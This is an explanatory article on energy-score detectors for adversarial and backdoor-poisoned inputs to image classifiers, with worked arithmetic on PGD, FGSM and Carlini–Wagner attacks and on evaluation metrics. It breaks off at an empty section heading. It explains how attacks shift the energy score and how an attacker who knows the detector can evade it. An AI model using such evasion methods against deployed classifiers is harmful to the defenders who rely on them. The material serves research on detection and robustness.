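# Energy-based scores for detecting adversarial and poisoned inputs, and what makes an attack stealthy

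## Classifiers, attacks and detectors: the background

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Attackers can make it err by altering its inputs or tampering with its training data. To choose a class, the classifier computes a number for each one. Some detectors look for attacks by combining these numbers into a single score and flagging inputs whose score is unusual. One such score is the energy score, a logarithm of a sum over all the classes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* for recognising inputs unlike the training data, and Beadini and Masi (2023) applied it to deliberately altered images in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*. Whether it catches an attack depends on how the attack works and how much the attacker knew about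 the detector.

### From input to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in the common benchmark CIFAR-10, has 3,072 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs one raw number per class, called a logit, so a network for CIFAR-10's ten classes outputs ten logits. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit.

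Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest probability, here 84%, is the softmax confidence.

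A classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, should not be read as the chance that its answer is right. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability, even on meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They also found that wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence than right ones, so low confidence can still serve as a warning sign.

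The weights start out random, and training sets them using labelled examples and a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the photograph above shows a dog, the loss is 0.17; if it shows a cat, the loss is 2.17. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes the cross-entropy in terms of logits, as the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the logit of the correct class. The first term is the energy score with its sign reversed. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. If the photograph shows a dog, the slopes are: −0.16 for dog, +0.11 for cat and +0.04 for horse. Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, so the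 dog logit rises and the other two fall. Another textbook, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), points out that the softmax probabilities have a fixed total, so raising one class's probability lowers the combined probability of the rest. The developer repeats the step over the whole training set many times, then measures accuracy on examples held back from training.

### Attacks at test time

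NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on classifiers by whether they happen during training or after deployment. After deployment, the weights are fixed and the attacker alters the input. The aim is an adversarial example, an input that the classifier gets wrong even though the change is so slight that a person would still name it correctly.

An attacker finds the change with the same calculus that developers use in training, but computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel instead of each weight, and uses it to raise the loss instead of lowering it. A budget, ε, limits the change so that the attacker can't simply replace the dog with a cat. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines an attack model as a set of allowed perturbations. In the most common one, no pixel value may change by more than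 ε. Beadini and Masi allow 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Other researchers limit the number of changed pixels, or the Euclidean distance between the two images.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to show why a change of only eight steps per pixel value can matter. A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If all *n* inputs move by ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average size *m*, the sum grows by ε × *m* × *n*. With 3,072 pixel values, a budget of 8/255 and weights averaging 0.1 in size, it grows by about 9.6, while the dog's score in the example was only 2 higher than the cat's. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, which is why a classifier can be robust to noise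 and still be fooled by an attack.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this directly by computing the slope once and moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A detector that flags low confidence would probably have missed most of them.

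Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes a single large one:

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the image after *t* steps, *y* is its true label, and ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and α is the step size. The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With a single step and α equal to ε, the formula is FGSM. Beadini and Masi run 40 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255, so without clipping a pixel could move by up to 40/255.

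To test whether PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points within the budget for five test images from each of two datasets. The runs ended at distinct images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the conjecture concerns attacks that maximise this particular loss. An attacker who also wants to evade a detector has a different objective, so resistance to plain PGD is little evidence of resistance to that attacker.

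PGD in this form is untargeted, so it pushes the image away from the correct class without choosing which wrong class results. A targeted attack steers towards a chosen class. The best known is Carlini and Wagner's, described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). It searches for the image that minimises the squared distance from the original plus a penalty that shrinks as the target's logit overtakes the highest of the others. A parameter κ sets how large a lead to seek. With κ at zero the attack stops as soon as the label flips, while with a high κ it continues until the classifier assigns the wrong class high confidence. Both results count as successes, but they have quite different logits, and an energy-based score is computed only from the logits.

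### Attacks at training time

Poisoning means planting or altering training examples. The older kind aims to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy, and sometimes a single example can do this. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) describe an attack on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends on a few of its training examples. One poisoned digit raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Neural networks should be harder to damage this way because, as Miller and colleagues note, poisoning 10% of a million training examples would mean optimising 100,000 images. NIST also observes that anyone who monitors ordinary accuracy will usually notice the damage.

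In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and labels them all with a class of the attacker's choosing. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. It behaves normally on images without the trigger, so checking its accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack, describes a US street sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a sticker. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. The paper makes high accuracy one of the attacker's goals, because the customer tests the delivered model on private data and rejects it if it falls below a target accuracy. Even after Gu and colleagues retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced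 its accuracy by 25% on average.

Changing the labels can expose a poisoning attack, because someone who looks through the data may notice a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct and alter only the images, but according to NIST they need more poisoned samples. The extra samples give data-cleaning methods more to find.

According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data, because the attacker must plant the trigger during training and later include it in a test input. A defender can therefore score the poisoned samples before or during training and the triggered inputs afterwards, but a method that detects one may not detect the other.

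### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score-based detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using a calibration set, a batch of inputs scored beforehand. If the set contains only clean inputs, the defender can choose the false alarm rate in advance. For a 5% rate, the defender places the threshold so that 5% of the set's scores lie beyond it. Liu and colleagues set their threshold this way, on normal data. Beadini and Masi choose a threshold that balances detections against false alarms, which also requires examples of the attack. Miller and colleagues warn that detectors trained on known attacks do poorly against unfamiliar ones, and a threshold tuned on one attack carries some of the same risk.

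The defender also has to decide whether to treat high or low energies as suspicious. Liu and colleagues flag high energies, while Beadini and Masi flag low ones.

From here on, an attacked input is the positive case. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose five clean inputs have suspicion scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four attacked inputs have 3.5, 6, 8 and 9.

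| Flag everything above | Attacked inputs flagged | TPR | Clean inputs flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 7.5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a more useful interpretation of the AUROC as the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. In the example, the attacked input scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs of one attacked and one clean input, so the AUROC is 85%. Random guessing gives 50%. A result far below 50% means that the defender picked the wrong end of the scale, and changing the score's sign turns 10% into 90%. A result near 50% is harder to interpret, because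 attacks that push the score to both extremes can also produce it, and a detector with two thresholds would catch those attacks.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a detector derived from softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign inputs. Its AUROC was 89.9%, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of the normal images, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

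Even an FPR of 5% produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector with that FPR flags about 50,000 clean inputs and at most 100 attacks.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model produces an output the attacker wants. When a detector is in place, Miller and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it also avoids detection.

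### When the normal input is the positive case

Much of the evidence on energy scores comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs of a kind absent from the training data. Many papers in that field count the *normal* input as positive, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the work of Liu and colleagues, and *ProtoGCD* (2025). Others count the out-of-distribution input as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes authors for citing one another's work while switching between the two conventions without saying so.

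Switching which class counts as positive reverses the meaning of a popular measure, "FPR at 95% TPR". Liu and colleagues report 33.01% for the energy score, averaged over six collections of foreign images. They treat normal images as positive, so the detector accepts 95% of normal images and about a third of foreign ones. With foreign images as positive, the same result is a TPR of 67% at an FPR of 5%. A reader who assumes that convention would misread the 33.01% as the share of normal images flagged.

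The two versions can give different results on the same data. The example above has so few inputs that "95%" has to mean all of them. A threshold that catches every attacked input also flags 40% of the clean ones, while a threshold that passes every clean input misses 50% of the attacks. Only the AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, provided the score's sign is flipped along with the labels.

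### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the classifier and can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the resulting input to fool the original. A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier, including its weights, and can run PGD as written above. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between.

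Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type and how the defender trained it but lacks its parameters, and one who knows it completely. They show how much this knowledge matters by testing a detector that adds an "adversarial" class to a digit classifier. It flagged 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, they succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

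Papers define "white-box" differently. Miller and colleagues use it for attackers with full knowledge of the classifier and any defence added to it, while the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses it for attackers who know only the classifier. A paper can therefore report excellent detection of white-box attacks even if none of those attacks took the detector into account.

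Sources disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. NIST wants defenders to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may have the whole classifier, but find it less plausible that the same attacker has the whole detector. Their argument is reasonable for a detector with its own secret weights, but much weaker for energy-based scores. The energy score has no parameters of its own, which Liu and colleagues emphasise as an advantage, so an attacker who has the classifier and guesses which score the defender uses can compute it exactly. Only the threshold remains secret, and the attacker can estimate it from a batch of clean inputs.

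## The energy score and how it differs from softmax confidence

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits, while the energy score also depends on how large they are. The formula is

E(x) = −T · log Σ exp( fᵢ(x) / T )

where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class *i*, the sum runs over all the classes, and log is the natural logarithm. T, the temperature, is a positive constant that is usually 1. For the photograph with logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse, the exponentials add up to 64.7, so the energy is −log 64.7, or −4.17.

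The name comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are more likely than high-energy ones. The class energy E(x,y) of an input x and a class y is minus the logit of that class, so the dog photograph has class energies of −4, −2 and −1. The formula combines these into one number for the whole input, the free energy.

The energy score is never far from minus the largest logit, because the exponential makes the top class dominate the sum. With *K* classes and T = 1, the score is at most log *K* lower, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The temperature T controls how much the other classes count. As T approaches zero, the score becomes exactly minus the largest logit. As T grows, the score approaches minus the average logit, apart from a constant that is the same for every input. The average is a poor guide to whether any class stands out. Liu and colleagues found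 that detection got worse as they raised T from 1 to 1,000, and they recommend leaving it at 1.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

With T = 1, the softmax confidence is the exponential of the largest logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives

log(softmax confidence) = largest logit + E(x)

For the dog photograph this is 4 − 4.17 = −0.17, the logarithm of 84%. If every logit rises by 10, the largest logit rises by 10 and the energy falls by 10, so the confidence stays where it was. Two inputs can therefore have the same confidence and very different energies, or nearly the same energy and very different confidences:

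| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| 15, 11, 10 | 0.976 | −15.02 |
| 3.93, 3.93, 3.93 | 0.333 | −5.03 |

Liu and colleagues argue that this makes confidence the worse detector. Inputs like the training data tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy than other inputs, and the log of the confidence is the sum of the two, so the differences partly cancel. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number a confidence of 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the equation above, the top logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10, so almost all of the difference in energy comes from the top logit. One pair proves little, but their histograms show the same pattern over many images. The confidences of both kinds are bunched near 1, and the energies are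 more spread out.

### The density argument

Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, with higher energy meaning lower density. Density is low where training data are rare, so on this reading a high-energy input is unusual, which is why they flag inputs with high energy.

The argument starts from the Boltzmann form, which turns any energy into a density:

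p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z, the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, is the normalising constant that makes the total probability 1. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed how to get such a density from an ordinary classifier. It defines the joint model of inputs and classes as p(x,y) = exp(−E(x,y)) / Z. Summing over the classes gives the Boltzmann form above, with the energy score as E(x). Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax probabilities. Every classifier therefore implies a density, with log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

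Nobody can compute Z for a real image classifier, since that would mean integrating over all possible images. A detector can still rank inputs without Z, because Z is the same for all of them. The bigger problem is that the equation holds for any network, including one with random weights. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) still presents the link as a proposition, but one about the "model-implied data density". Whether that density resembles the real one depends on training.

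Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data overall. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers that class's energy, and the correct class usually dominates the sum in the energy score.

Some arithmetic shows when this is right. If a small training step of size η acts directly on the logits, the energy changes by η × (the sum of the squared probabilities − the probability of the correct class). For the dog photograph, the difference in parentheses is 0.727 − 0.844 = −0.117, so the energy falls. If the same photograph were labeled cat, the difference would be 0.727 − 0.114 = +0.613, and the energy would rise. Such a step never raises the energy when the correct class has the highest probability, but the decrease shrinks as the confidence approaches 1.

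Fitting a density also requires more than lowering the energy of the training data. Grathwohl and colleagues write out the full gradient, which lowers the energy at training examples and raises it at examples drawn from the model. Cross-entropy lacks the second part, so nothing in it stops the energy from falling everywhere at once.

The most serious objection is that cross-entropy doesn't determine the energy. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that adding any value c(x) to all the logits of an input leaves its class probabilities unchanged. The loss depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't change either, but the energy falls by c(x). Because c(x) can differ between inputs, two classifiers can agree on every prediction and have the same loss, yet rank inputs by energy in opposite orders.

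*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives a simple example in which each input x is a single number from one of two equally common classes. The classes follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on 2 and −2. Two different sets of logits both give the ideal class probabilities. The first set is minus half the squared distance from x to each centre. The second is 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which is larger than the first by x²/2 in both logits.

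| Input x | True density | Softmax confidence | Energy, squared-distance logits | Energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the classes) | 0.054 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.20 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 6 (far outlier) | 0.00007 | 1.0000 | 8.00 | −10.00 |

With the squared-distance logits, the energy follows the density exactly and the outlier stands out. With the linear logits, the outlier has the lowest energy of the three, so a detector that flags high energies would miss it. The linear version is more realistic, because the last layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. In a deep network those inputs are learned features, so the energy does not necessarily behave this badly. But if it does follow the data, that is due to the architecture and the course of training, since the loss is the same either way.

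### What happens when the energy is trained as a density

Softmax confidence can detect outliers better than energy does, even after a network is trained to make its energy a better density. Such training should improve detection if energy detects outliers because it approximates a density. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 by adding the missing half of the gradient, using noisy gradient steps to generate images from the model. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.9%. With house numbers as the outliers, the network's density had an AUROC of 67%, compared with 89% for its softmax confidence and 93% for an ordinary classifier's confidence.

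Liu and colleagues compared their results with these. The energy of their ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 91% on house numbers, 87% on images from the related benchmark CIFAR-100, and 78% on photographs of celebrities. The density that Grathwohl and colleagues trained had AUROCs of 67%, 67% and 75%. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the density explanation, but it is some evidence against it.

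Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) got partly contrary results in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. They used three methods to train energies as densities, on tabular data as well as images. All three did better on average than an ordinary classifier's energy, with relative gains of 36% to 63% in average precision, a measure related to AUROC. However, the trained energies had no consistent advantage over normalizing flows, which are density models built from a series of reversible steps, and the ordinary classifier's energy was the best of all at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. When they gave the classification loss more weight, the model's density grew exponentially with distance from the data, as it does with the linear logits in the table above.

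Even a perfect model of the normal data's density would be an imperfect outlier detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability that an input is an outlier depends on how common it is among outliers relative to how common it is in the normal data, and the density of the normal data gives only the second. In the paper's example, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2. The exact density treats −2 and +2 as equally unusual, although outliers are far more common near +2, and its AUROC is about 86%. A very inaccurate model, with its centre shifted towards minus infinity, ranks larger numbers as more suspicious and gets 92%. Density also depends on the units. Measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale changes which images have the highest density, but not which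 images are outliers.

The density argument makes it plausible that familiar inputs have low energy, but it doesn't guarantee this for a particular network, so experiments have to show whether the energy score is useful.

### The 2020 results

Liu and colleagues popularized the energy score with an experiment on a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They tested it on six collections of images from outside the training distribution, including textures, house numbers and scenes. With each score's threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, softmax confidence wrongly accepted 51.04% of the outside images on average, and energy wrongly accepted 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%.

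Much of energy's gain over softmax confidence came from particular datasets. On cropped images from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, the share of missed outliers fell from 30.80% with confidence to 8.26% with energy. On textures, it fell only from 59.28% to 52.79%, and the AUROC dropped from 88.50% to 85.22%. Energy also had the lower AUROC on images of house numbers, the dataset that supplied the illustrative pair. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, energy still missed 73.60% of outliers, compared with 80.41% for confidence.

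Morteza and Li tested a version of the energy score that is closer to a real density. They fitted Gaussian distributions to the network's internal features and used the resulting distances in place of the logits. This lowered the share of outliers missed from 73.60% to 57.03% on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 33.01% to 37.21% on CIFAR-10, even though the AUROC on CIFAR-10 improved.

Liu and colleagues got much larger gains by retraining the network with a penalty on the energy itself:

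penalty = max(0, E(normal) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

Normal images incur the penalty when their energy is above the margin m_in, and outliers when theirs is below m_out. The main text of the paper gives candidate values between −3 and −7 for m_in and between −15 and −27 for m_out, but the appendix reports the best values for CIFAR-10 as −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out. The appendix must be right, because with the ranges in the main text, an energy of −10 would incur no penalty for either kind of image, so training would not push their energies apart.

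This fine-tuning sets what cross-entropy leaves free, so it can move the energies far without hurting the classifier. The share of missed outliers fell to 3.32%, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.16% to 4.87%. An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, trains on the same extra images but pushes their class probabilities to be more equal, and it missed 8.53% of outliers.

Both methods need outliers during training. Liu and colleagues used a huge collection of small images from the web, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training on these images may help less if a defender expects a different kind of foreign input. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, but they didn't test the energy penalty in that experiment.

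### Where the score stands in 2026

The energy score is no longer a safe first choice. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 15 existing detectors on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which split the image into patches and compare them. The table gives the average AUROC on five collections of unattacked outliers.

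| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 82.68% | 92.09% | 70.70% | 77.27% |
| Softmax confidence | 80.63% | 87.13% | 79.78% | 81.53% |
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 91.86% | 75.92% | 80.23% |
| Generalised entropy | 83.31% | 92.83% | 83.82% | 84.97% |
| Best of the 15 | 88.94% | 92.83% | 85.19% | 85.36% |

The maximum logit is the limit of the negative energy as T approaches zero. Generalised entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. *VOLTA* (2026) describes it as applicable to any trained softmax classifier.

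Energy ranked second of the 15 on RegNet and eleventh on ViT-B/16. At the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, it flagged 38% of normal images on RegNet and 89% on ViT-B/16. Gursoy and Mansard count the outlier as the positive case, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from 2020. The average AUROC over the four classifiers was 80.7% for energy and 82.3% for plain softmax confidence.

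On both transformers in the table, the two scores that use only probabilities beat the two that use the size of the logits. On both convolutional networks, energy beats confidence. The size of the logits seems to be useful information in some networks and noise in others, as one would expect if the loss does not constrain it. Four classifiers are too few to tell whether the difference comes from the architecture or the training.

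Gursoy and Mansard point to a related weakness. Some classes have systematically larger logits than others, whatever the image, and raw energy mixes this bias with the evidence from the input. They subtract each class's average logit before computing the energy, but recommend using the result as one part of a combined score, not as a replacement for raw energy.

Li and colleagues think scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label rather than whether an input is an outlier. A photograph with several objects in it may fit several labels and still be a normal ImageNet image. When they compared such photographs with real outliers, the AUROC of these scores was only around 60%. The opposite error also occurs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be sure that an airplane is a cat if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Across 14 models with ImageNet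 as the normal data, the logit-based scores, including energy, accepted over 60% of outliers on average at the threshold that accepted 95% of normal images.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the uncertainty over labels, so "label uncertainty" isn't quite a fair description of energy. A weaker form of the criticism still holds, because the logits come from features that the network learned for telling known classes apart, and an object from outside those classes can have plenty of those features.

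The hardest natural outliers are those that most resemble the training classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 of them from ImageNet's validation set, where they were mislabelled. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The paper tested 21 detectors, including energy, on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. At the threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64.4% of the outliers. Energy wasn't the best detector for any of the eight classifiers.

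## How adversarial examples change the energy

An attack can raise or lower the energy of an image. Attacks that keep increasing the loss after the image is misclassified often push the energy far below that of clean images. Attacks that stop soon after the predicted label changes leave the energy almost unchanged or raise it slightly. The direction also depends on the classifier. This is why a detector with a single threshold can catch nearly every attack in one experiment and do no better than chance in another.

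### The loss as a difference between two energies

The cross-entropy loss is the class energy of the correct class minus the energy of the whole input:

loss = E(x,y) − E(x)

For the dog photograph this is −4 − (−4.17) = 0.17, the same loss as before. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, use this equation to explain what an attack does to the energy. An untargeted attack follows the slope of the loss uphill, and the slope now has two parts:

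∇loss = ∇E(x,y) − ∇E(x)

The first part raises the class energy of the correct class by lowering its logit, and the second lowers the energy of the input by raising the logits overall.

The two parts conflict at the start of an attack. The correct class has the largest logit and dominates the sum inside E(x), so lowering that logit raises the energy. The conflict disappears once a wrong class dominates the sum. The correct logit then contributes little to it, and raising the wrong logit both increases the loss and lowers the energy.

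The dog photograph shows the turning point. Suppose an attacker could change its three logits directly, moving each one at every step by the slope of the loss with respect to it. The first step is the reverse of a training step, so it raises the energy where training would lower it. Later steps do the opposite:

| Step | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Top class and confidence | Loss | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
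| 0 | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | dog, 84% | 0.17 | −4.17 |
| 4 | 3.1, 2.7, 1.2 | dog, 54% | 0.61 | −3.69 |
| 5 | 2.6, 3.1, 1.3 | cat, 55% | 1.04 | −3.67 |
| 7 | 1.1, 4.4, 1.5 | cat, 92% | 3.36 | −4.48 |
| 10 | −1.8, 7.3, 1.6 | cat, 99.7% | 9.12 | −7.28 |

The energy peaks at step 5, when the label changes. By step 7 it is below that of the clean photograph, and each later step lowers it by nearly 1. If the attacker stops at step 5, the image has slightly high energy and low confidence, but by step 10 it has very low energy and almost perfect confidence in the wrong answer.

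The table is only a guide to real attacks, because they change pixels, and which logits move together depends on the network. The loss also doesn't guarantee that the energy will fall. When the cat logit is far ahead, the loss is roughly the cat logit minus the dog logit, so it can keep growing because the dog logit falls, which has almost no effect on the energy.

A targeted attack reduces the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of increasing the loss for the correct one, so both parts of the slope change sign and the second part now pushes the energy up. If the target is "cat", the first step uses the same arithmetic as training on a dog photograph labeled "cat", which raised the energy. Nothing then drives the energy to extreme values, because the loss for the target approaches zero as the target's probability approaches 1, and the slopes shrink with it.

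Under the density that Grathwohl and colleagues derived from a classifier, low energy means high probability. An image altered by PGD can therefore count as more typical of the data than clean images, and the detector of Liu and colleagues, which flags high energies, would miss it. Mirza and colleagues stress that such images are likely only under the model's density and are outliers relative to the real data.

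### Which attacks raise the energy and which lower it

Mirza and colleagues checked these predictions on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. They extended the comparison to ImageNet in a follow-up paper, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack. The two papers agree on most of the pattern:

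| Attack | What it optimises | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size | Cross-entropy, over many steps | Down |
| PGD-KL | Difference from the clean prediction, over many steps | Down |
| FGSM | Cross-entropy, in one step | Up |
| APGD-T | Cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class | Up |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) | Gap between two logits | None, or slightly up |
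| Square | Loss, by random search without slopes | Almost none |

FGSM and PGD increase the same loss but move the energy in opposite directions. Mirza and colleagues suggest that a single step is too coarse an approximation. The dog example gives a more specific reason. FGSM computes its slope once, at the clean image, where the correct class still dominates the sum, so lowering its logit raises the energy. PGD keeps recomputing the slope after the label has changed.

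C&W changes the energy so little because its penalty depends only on the difference between logits and does not include E(x). An attacker can close the gap between two logits by raising the wrong one or lowering the right one. Mirza and colleagues found that in the targeted version of the attack, the network mostly lowered the competing logit instead of raising the target's.

An attack can lower the energy without causing a misclassification. PGD-KL lowered the energy about as much as PGD did, but the WideResNet still classified 30% of the images correctly, compared with 0% under PGD. For a small part of the data, PGD-KL raised the logit of the correct class. A detector that flags low energies would flag such images even though the classifier gets them right.

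PGD lowers the energy, which means the logits get larger. The probability of the correct class decreases, but after a long attack the confidence in the wrong class is usually high. The 2025 paper's description of the drop in energy as a sign of "decreased overall confidence" is therefore misleading.

### Beadini and Masi's detector

Beadini and Masi were, to their knowledge, the first to use the energy score to detect adversarial examples. They started from the observation that PGD lowers the energy and that more steps lower it further. On one of their classifiers, the attack reduced accuracy from 84% to 0% early in the run, and the average energy kept falling as the attack continued.

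The detector flags an input if E(x) is at or below a threshold *t*. It requires no training and no extra computation, since the classifier has already produced the logits. To choose *t*, Beadini and Masi use the G-mean:

G-mean = √( TPR × (1 − FPR) )

The G-mean is high only if the detector catches most attacks and also passes most clean images, and computing the TPR takes attacked images.

They tested the detector with ResNet10, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with much larger images.

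| Dataset | Attack | Budget | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imagenette | PGD | 8/255 | 98.24% | 1.37% |
| imagenette | PGD | 16/255 | 99.6% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 8/255 | 98.38% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | APGD | 8/255 | 85.45% | 1.19% |

The larger budget made the attack easier to detect, as expected if a larger budget pushes the energy further down. Beadini and Masi list two older detectors for comparison on CIFAR-10. One combines a density estimate with the network's uncertainty and caught 92.27% of PGD examples. The other measures how an input's neighbours are spread around it and caught 94.39%. Both figures come from an earlier review, not from tests on the same ResNet10, so the energy score's advantage is less certain than it seems.

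The APGD result is the most informative, because an attacker can easily switch from PGD to a variant of it. The detector missed about one in seven APGD images, compared with one in 60 for PGD. Beadini and Masi present APGD as an attack the detector had not seen. However, the false positive rate differs between the two attacks. It would be the same if they had used one threshold on one set of clean images, so it is unclear whether the 85.45% detection rate reflects a threshold chosen without any APGD examples.

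All four tests use many-step attacks on the cross-entropy, the kind most likely to lower the energy. The table has no results for FGSM, C&W or targeted attacks, and a detector that flags only low energies should do badly on them. Beadini and Masi also found that a variant of PGD can evade their detector by keeping the energy near its normal level.

### Ten attacks on ImageNet classifiers

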